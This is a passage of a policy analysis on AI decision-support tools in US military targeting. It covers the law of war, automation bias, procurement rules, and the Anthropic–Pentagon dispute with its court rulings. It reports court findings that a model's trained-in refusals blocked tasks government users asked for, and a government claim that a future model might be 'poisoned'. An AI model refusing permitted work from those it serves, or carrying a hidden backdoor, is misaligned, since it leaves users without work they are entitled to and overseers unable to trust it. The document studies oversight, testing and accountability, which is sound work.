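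The Pentagon's main targeting doctrine has changed since the public 2018 edition. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without publishing it. The new version envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools "do not autonomously select and strike targets".

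Both statements can be true, since AI could start a search or open a target file without firing a weapon. The change still matters for oversight because a supervisor has to notice when something has gone wrong, and the students in the cockpit experiment often failed to notice. A doctrine that relies on supervision needs evidence that supervisors can do better.

### What the law of war requires of a commander

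Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest written statement of the relevant law. Unlike Britain, the United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept the basic rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

**Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Displaced families are not lawful targets, even if a file lists their shelter as a workshop.

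**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both estimates can come from a summary. If the Marev file omits the families and exaggerates the drone production, the expected harm looks too small and the advantage too large.

The duty to take precautions is the one most relevant to checking a model. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military situation, so a crew with one minute to stop an incoming missile can do less than a planning staff with a week.

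The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, not by what investigators discover later. A commander who relied in good faith on a carefully prepared file may have acted lawfully even though civilians died. What the commander knew about the software therefore matters. A commander who had good reason to trust a summary is in a different legal position from one who knew that the tool often omitted reports and could have asked for the originals.

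A single accuracy figure is not enough for that judgement. Suppose staff use software to screen 1,000 buildings, 50 of which have a military use. The software correctly flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Its developer could truthfully call it 90% accurate, because it classified 900 of the 1,000 buildings correctly. But a commander needs to know how many of the flagged buildings are military:

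> military share of flagged buildings = 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

About two in three flagged buildings would be civilian. If an analyst then checked all 140 using different evidence, and was also right 90% of the time, they would confirm about 40 of the military buildings and wrongly confirm about 10 of the civilian ones. That would raise the military share of the confirmed buildings to 81%. The improvement depends on the software and the analyst making errors independently. If the analyst only reads the software's own explanation, the share could stay close to 32%.

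Language models need more specific tests because they can fail in more ways than a yes-or-no classifier. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. A commander can learn little from so wide a range about a tool that summarizes intercepts. It would help more to know how often the tool states a claim more strongly than its source does or misses a relevant report, in which languages, and whether testers measured this on the model now in use.

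Commanders need to know when to distrust a model, but they do not have to understand its internal calculations, just as they do not have to know how to build a radar. The more an armed force learns about a tool's typical errors, the harder it becomes to defend skipping a quick check that would have caught one.

Time pressure can limit how much checking is feasible, but commanders sometimes create that pressure themselves. They cannot control how soon an incoming missile will hit, but if they choose to strike 1,000 fixed targets in a day, they have a weaker argument that checking the files was not feasible. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance if it gives an enemy time to launch its own attack, so the law does not set a minimum number of minutes per target.

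### The dispute over AI in the targeting cycle

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply these legal duties to software that advises human decision-makers. They argue that the debate over autonomous weapons has distracted from systems that influence human decisions much earlier. Kahn and colleagues cite this article as one of several warning that operators could become passive recipients of a machine's output, which could lead to biased choices and more accidents.

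This concern fits the Marev case, where a lawyer who relied on the model's summary could apply the law correctly to the wrong facts.

Kahn and colleagues think that critics often blame the software for human error. They make an exception, citing Dorsey and Bo, for cases where an organization's procedures tell operators to follow recommendations uncritically. On this view, armed forces should concentrate on training and procedures, and the relatively low error rate among West Point cadets offers some hope that training works.

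The US government was more optimistic in a 2018 paper for the United Nations, which argued that new technology in weapons could reduce harm to civilians, for example by giving commanders a better picture of who is nearby. The same reasoning applies to language models. A tool that searched every file on Marev, under every local name, for signs of civilians might have found the families that a hurried officer would miss. If such a tool were available and reliable, the duty to take feasible precautions could require a commander to use it.

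These positions are more compatible than they look. The same model could be used to search for reasons not to strike, which can support the law's protections, or to nominate targets faster than staff can verify them, which strains those protections. The evidence that people miss what a decision aid leaves out is currently stronger than the evidence that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths.

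### Whether advisory software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by that article but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The question is whether a program that recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

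Klonowska argues in *Article 36* (2022) for extending weapons reviews to decision-support systems. "Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". A system that influences whom an army attacks can also affect civilians more than a new type of rifle. A review would also require someone to gather test results before the system was used in war.

One argument against reviewing language models as weapons is that a traditional review asks whether a weapon is banned or indiscriminate by nature, while a summary injures nobody until a person acts on it. Armies do not review maps or radios as weapons. The same language model might also write both a leave policy and a target file. If every model and update needed a full review, the lawyers could fall behind or start approving them as a formality.

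A sensible middle course would be to review each use of a model rather than the model itself. Using a model to write leave policies would need no weapons review, but using it to draft target nominations would, and the lawyers would reopen the review if the model, its sources or its task changed significantly. Each strike would still need its own legal advice, because a review can establish that a tool usually preserves qualifiers such as "may", but not that it did so in a particular report.

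### British, NATO and United Nations texts

Several other policies cover advisory software more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does, though most are less specific about what has to happen.

| Text | Does it cover decision-support software? | Main wording on people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Binding Pentagon policy |
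| British JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | "Appropriate human oversight" | Binding defence ministry policy |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias | Not legally binding |
| UN expert group's draft (May 2025) | No, only weapons | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Draft |

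JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is the British defence ministry's instruction for putting its AI principles into practice. It applies to AI throughout the ministry's work, so its scope doesn't depend on what counts as a weapon system. It makes senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the British phrase on human oversight with the American one. Both contain the word "appropriate", and neither phrase alone specifies how many sources an officer should open.

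NATO's six principles for AI include lawfulness, reliability, and explainability and traceability. The last applies well to language models because it calls for AI applications that people can understand and review. Member states decide how to apply it, so two allies could share a summary through Maven even if they had tested the software to different standards.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that suit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Including people who approve the output is useful because a commander may never use the software. But in the cockpit experiments, training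 that only taught students about the bias did not help them catch unannounced events, so a state could follow this provision and see little improvement.

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons works under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its May 2025 draft would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect the bias, somebody has to measure how often users accept wrong output, which a training course alone does not do. The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so even if states adopted it, it would probably not apply to a summarizing tool.

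The United States and China may also have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to this at their November 2026 talks, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks records the agreement. "Involved" could also mean anything from investigating a target for a week to pressing a button.

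In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a written account the White House published of their meeting. That earlier commitment is narrower and clearer than Bessent's version because it concerns one identifiable decision, while his would cover thousands a day. Neither country has explained how the other could verify those decisions.

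### What conduct would breach each standard

Officials and campaigners use three main phrases for the human role. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act before a weapon engages a target. "Appropriate human judgement" is the American standard. The campaign group Article 36 popularized "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have adopted it.

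The differences are easier to see if an inspector applies each phrase to the same conduct.

| What an inspector finds | Human in the loop | Appropriate human judgement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon chose and attacked a target that no person had approved | Breach | Not necessarily | Probably a breach |
| An officer approved 200 targets in an hour and opened no sources | No breach | Unclear | Probably a breach |
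| An officer was not allowed to see the reports behind a summary | No breach | Unclear | Probably a breach |
| Staff used a new model for targeting before anyone had tested it | No breach | A breach if Directive 3000.09 covers the tool | Probably a breach |

"Human in the loop" is the easiest standard to verify, because an inspector only needs a record of the approval, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without checking anything. The officer who approved 200 targets met the standard because a person approved each one, even though he or she had an average of only 18 seconds per target. For software that only advises, the standard adds almost no new requirement, since someone already has to act on the advice.

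The United States told the UN expert group in 2018 that the word "appropriate" in "appropriate human judgement" was flexible because no single level of judgement suits every context. A ship's crew facing a missile may need automatic defences, while officers planning a strike on a tile works can take longer to decide. This flexibility means that an inspector must decide what was appropriate before finding a breach. The directive's more specific rules, such as those on operator training and testing after changes, are easier to enforce.

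"Meaningful human control" is the standard closest to testing whether the person could have caught an error. Horowitz and Scharre suggest in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that it requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. An officer who cannot see the original reports would struggle to meet the second condition. But states disagree about the phrase, and a strict reading could prohibit some defensive weapons that navies have used for decades. It is also hard to prove from a log that a decision was informed, because an officer can open a report without understanding it.

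All three standards would be easier to enforce if armed forces added a measure of performance, such as a rule that reviewers must catch more than 90% of the errors planted in practice files. The test could use as few as 29 errors. Reviewers who catch exactly 90% of errors would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score would be good evidence that reviewers met the standard. The errors would have to include missing reports as well as altered words, and reviewers would have to work at their wartime pace.

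## What contracts and procurement rules require

US agencies buy many of their language models from private companies, so the contract terms determine much of what an analyst can check later. A commander can order reviewers to look for planted errors but cannot order a company to share its test results or give notice before it replaces a model, so the contract has to require the company to do both.

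In the fictional Marev case, a model described a shelter for displaced families as a drone workshop. A contract for that tool could have:

- limited it to tasks that testers had checked, such as translation
- required the supplier to share test results, including how often the model dropped words like "may"
- given the agency logs of every prompt, every answer and every report the search returned
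- required notice before anyone changed the model
- let the agency keep its prompts, corrections and test files if it changed suppliers
- named the official who could switch the tool off

Public rules touch on all six subjects. Most leave the wording to each agency, and the detailed clauses in classified contracts are rarely public.

### What the law asks of intelligence agencies' contracts

The law on the intelligence agencies' AI, which PolicyRisk reproduces, requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum guidelines for judging a model's performance. These must specify how performance objectives will be "developed and contractually enforced" when an agency buys from a supplier. For example, a contract might require that no more than 1 summary in 100 omit a qualifier, and reduce the supplier's payment if it misses that target. Congress left the director to decide what to measure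 and what targets to set.

The director must also set minimum documentation for products from outside suppliers, and standards for recording any synthetic data used in training. Those records are useful to testers because a model trained on synthetic phone calls may do well on a test made of synthetic calls but badly on real ones. A tester who doesn't know how the developer trained the model could miss the problem.

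Amendments from December 2025 require the intelligence community's chief information officer to give agencies model contract terms that cover rights in technical data, "minimize dependency on proprietary information" and favor products that work with other suppliers' products. Agencies must consider these terms but don't have to adopt them. An agency that rejects them may be unable to take its record of past errors with it when it changes suppliers.

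The amendments also call for secure facilities where agencies can test a model before buying it. The law covers intelligence agencies, so an Army targeting staff that buys the same tool is not guaranteed any of these measures.

### The 2024 guidance on acquiring models

Government lawyers wrote separate guidance in late 2024 on how intelligence agencies should acquire and use foundation models, including LLMs (*Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, 2024, archived online by AGORA). Feldman (2026) calls it an important first step in *The Collection Fallacy*, because the older privacy rules were designed for databases and a model stores patterns instead of records.

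Before acquiring a model, an agency should review the model's purpose, intended uses and, as far as practicable, training data. It should proceed only if the model's value outweighs the risks the agency cannot reduce. The guidance does not specify how accurate a model must be to meet this standard.

Most of the remaining text protects information about US persons. If a prompt returns information that the agency did not already hold, and an analyst saves or uses it, the agency should presume it has "collected" that information, and its privacy rules then apply. Agencies should "explore mechanisms" to make Americans' information traceable to the model and the activity that produced it. They should also consider what records, "if any", to keep of prompts meant to return such information.

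These duties are weak, and they would not help the families in Marev, who are foreigners. But software that can trace an American's name back to a prompt could also trace any other statement, so an agency that built it for privacy reasons could use it to check summaries.

It is unclear whether the interim guidance still applies, because it relied heavily on the risk framework that accompanied NSM-25, which NSPM-11 withdrew. Agencies may still follow the guidance out of habit or as internal policy.

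### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no supplier can prevent the use of a deployed system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House fact sheet describes this as a ban on doing any of these things without prior approval. The memorandum can be read more strictly, as allowing approval only for modifications and barring suppliers from ever having the ability to prevent a system's use, disable it or degrade it.

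The rule on modifications should help testers because, if officials have to approve a new version, somebody can examine it before analysts rely on it. But the rule could delay repairs. For example, a supplier that discovers its model treats people who share a name as one person might have to wait for permission to fix the model. NSPM-11 also does not require the supplier to report the fault.

Agencies had until October 3, 2026, to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The memorandum does not require them to publish the revised procedures. Test methods and a risk strategy were due the same day and could affect oversight more than the procedures, but they apparently have not been published yet.

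Having several suppliers makes it easier to switch off a faulty model, because the work can continue on another one, but it also requires much more testing. If an agency uses five models for ten tasks each and wants 500 test cases for every combination, it needs 25,000 cases. At 12 minutes each, the time assumed earlier for checking a summary against four reports, they would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. An agency under pressure to adopt every new model quickly may be tempted to test a few combinations and assume the rest are similar.

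Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements. It also interprets the penalty as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum does not mention usage limits as such. Writing "not for autonomous weapons" into a contract makes that limit a term of the deal but does not give the company the technical ability to stop the system. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes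 who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The clause against disabling a system addresses control, while the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was largely about lawful use.

### How the Anthropic contract broke down

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

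Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition would have stopped an analyst from using Claude to summarize the Marev reports. They probably would not have stopped a targeting officer from putting that summary into a target nomination either, since a commander would still have approved the strike.

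In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials, in his AI strategy memorandum, to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

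Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies, and Hegseth announced the designation. The war with Iran began on February 28, while the Pentagon still depended on Claude.

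The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload to other models by September and expected to move the rest that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

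### Who should decide what a model may do

The government's main argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but have no say over a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If so, a crew with a minute to stop a missile could have had to wait for Anthropic to answer.

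The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even without intending sabotage. This is a reasonable concern about any product an army cannot do without, but it supports having a second supplier more strongly than it supports punishing the existing one.

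Anthropic bases its case on what it knows about its own model. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company said it was describing how its models fail, not second-guessing military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

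A developer knows things about its model's weaknesses that a customer does not. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not directly observe how Claude performed on classified work. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore each had part of the evidence about whether a use was safe.

A contract could give the government the final say over lawful uses and require the supplier to state which uses it had tested, with the results, and which it advised against. An officer who chose an untested or discouraged use would at least do so knowingly. An "any lawful use" clause on its own establishes only what the buyer is allowed to do. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles still imply a duty to rule out untested uses, and that duty now falls almost entirely on the department.

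### What the two courts decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair hearing before acting against it. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that arguing openly over contract terms does not amount to that. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was then negotiating with the company. The day after the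 designation, he emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here". The judge added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

The judge found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Nor could it see the risk scores that the national security version recorded for prompts. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If that is right, hidden faults are a reason to test every supplier's models before use, including the ones that replaced Claude.

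On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in a 2-1 ruling under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

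Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin, she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product or extract its data, but not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The cases involve different laws, so both courts could be right about what each law covers. They disagree more directly about free speech, since one found retaliation and the other did not. The California judge stressed that Anthropic had no remote access, while the appeals court stressed refusals trained into the model, which need no remote access. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The California record indicates that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

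When a model refuses a task, targeting staff are inconvenienced, but they know at once that the tool has not done the job. A summary that changes "may have" to "are" causes no delay and attracts no attention, and neither court had to consider that kind of failure.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had earlier refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in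 three major cases since 2018.

The technology industry worries about the precedent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling and argues that it leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its objection is no surprise. But the uncertainty could also weaken oversight, because a supplier that fears being blacklisted over a disagreement may be slower to tell the Pentagon that its model is unsuited to a task.

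### Other suppliers' terms

Under Hegseth's January memorandum, the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and other AI suppliers should all include the "any lawful use" language. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

Contracts that permit the same uses can still differ in their safeguards. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's was collapsing. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor, hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his judgement needs independent support. To test it, a reviewer would need to know what the layer detects, whether it can block an output or only record it, and who reads the records.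 The same questions apply to Anthropic's own risk scores, which could not block anything.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google do not share their employers' commercial position and filed a brief in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic.

Constantin points out that a European supplier that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Allies that use American models could lose access to them, and NSPM-11's protection against being cut off applies only to US agencies. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. An allied intelligence service that lost access this way would need a copy of the model on its own network or a tested alternative.

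### Maven's budget

The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formally budgeted program in March 2026. For 2027, it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Congress and government auditors can more easily examine what the money buys when a project has a regular budget than when it relies on short-term funds.

They can answer that question only if the Pentagon says in advance what result it wants. The public figures for Maven measure use and capacity, which could both rise even if the share of wrong target files also rose. A more useful budget document would state, for each LLM tool, how many serious errors testers found per 1,000 summaries and how many of those errors staff caught.

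Measurement costs too little for expense to justify skipping it. Checking 1,000 summaries against four reports each would take about 200 hours at the earlier rate. At $100 an hour, that is $20,000, or less than 0.001% of the request. Getting security clearances for reviewers, writing realistic cases and repeating the exercise for other tasks and languages would cost far more but still be a small part of the total.

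### Testing again after a model change

Unlike an ordinary software update, a new version of Claude is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one. Moving between versions of Claude therefore requires new tests, just as switching to another company's model does.

Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and its cloud providers carry out security tests and independent evaluations, according to evidence from an Anthropic executive that the government also relied on in court. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, which is a sound but limited safeguard.

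A comparison between a model and a person doesn't show how well the person works with the model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 50 of the same 1,000 test summaries wrong and therefore have the same error rate. Only 20 of the wrong summaries are the same, so the new model fails on 30 that the old one got right. Suppose also that analysts have learned the old model's habits and catch 80% of its familiar kinds of error, but only 40% of unfamiliar ones.

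| | Familiar errors missed | Unfamiliar errors missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 of 50 | none | 10 |
| New model | 4 of 20 | 18 of 30 | 22 |

More than twice as many errors would reach the finished work, even though the score on the approval test had not changed. The catch rates are invented, and careful analysts might catch more errors with an unfamiliar tool because they trusted it less. Only a test with real users would show whether they catch more or fewer.

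Other changes also call for new tests. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The evidence in court was that a deployed model stays fixed. Even so, a fixed model may read intercepts less well after a militia adopts new slang. Agencies also change the search software, the instructions that accompany each question and the collection of reports. The law on intelligence agencies' AI addresses part of this problem by requiring the director to set guidelines for tracking other systems that depend on a model when an agency retrains or retires it. In Maven, those systems would include every function that staff built and adjusted around Claude.

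### Error rates, joint tests and records

An agency could show that its checks work if it had a measured error rate, a test of people and the model working together, and a record of prompts and outputs. The main public documents on buying and using these tools come close to requiring some of these.

| Document | Measured error rate | Test of people with the model | Prompts and outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
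| NSPM-11 | Testing required, no rate specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Law on intelligence agencies' AI | Performance goals, no figure | Not specified | Documents for auditors, contents left to policy |
| 2024 interim guidance | No | No | To be considered for Americans' information |
| ICD 505 | Testing required, no rate specified | No | Traceable as far as practicable |
| ICS 206-01, on open sources | Analysts cite performance figures | No | Prompt cited, some records kept for a year |

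The most specific of these, ICS 206-01, was written for open and commercial sources. None of the five requires an agency to measure how many model errors its staff catch. Classified contracts and the test methods that were due in October could include such a measure.

There are good reasons to leave figures out of general rules: a translation tool and a targeting tool should not have the same limit, and a published error rate could help an enemy. A rule can still require each agency to set a limit, measure against it and report the result to cleared overseers without publishing the numbers.

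Keeping prompts and outputs creates a security risk, because a spy who copied a complete log would see what every analyst was asking about. Agencies can reduce the risk by encrypting logs, restricting who reads them and deleting them on schedule. But inquiries are slow, and logs deleted too early may not be available to investigators. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school in Minab almost nine months after the strike, and any log that a contractor deleted after 90 days would have been gone by the end of May.
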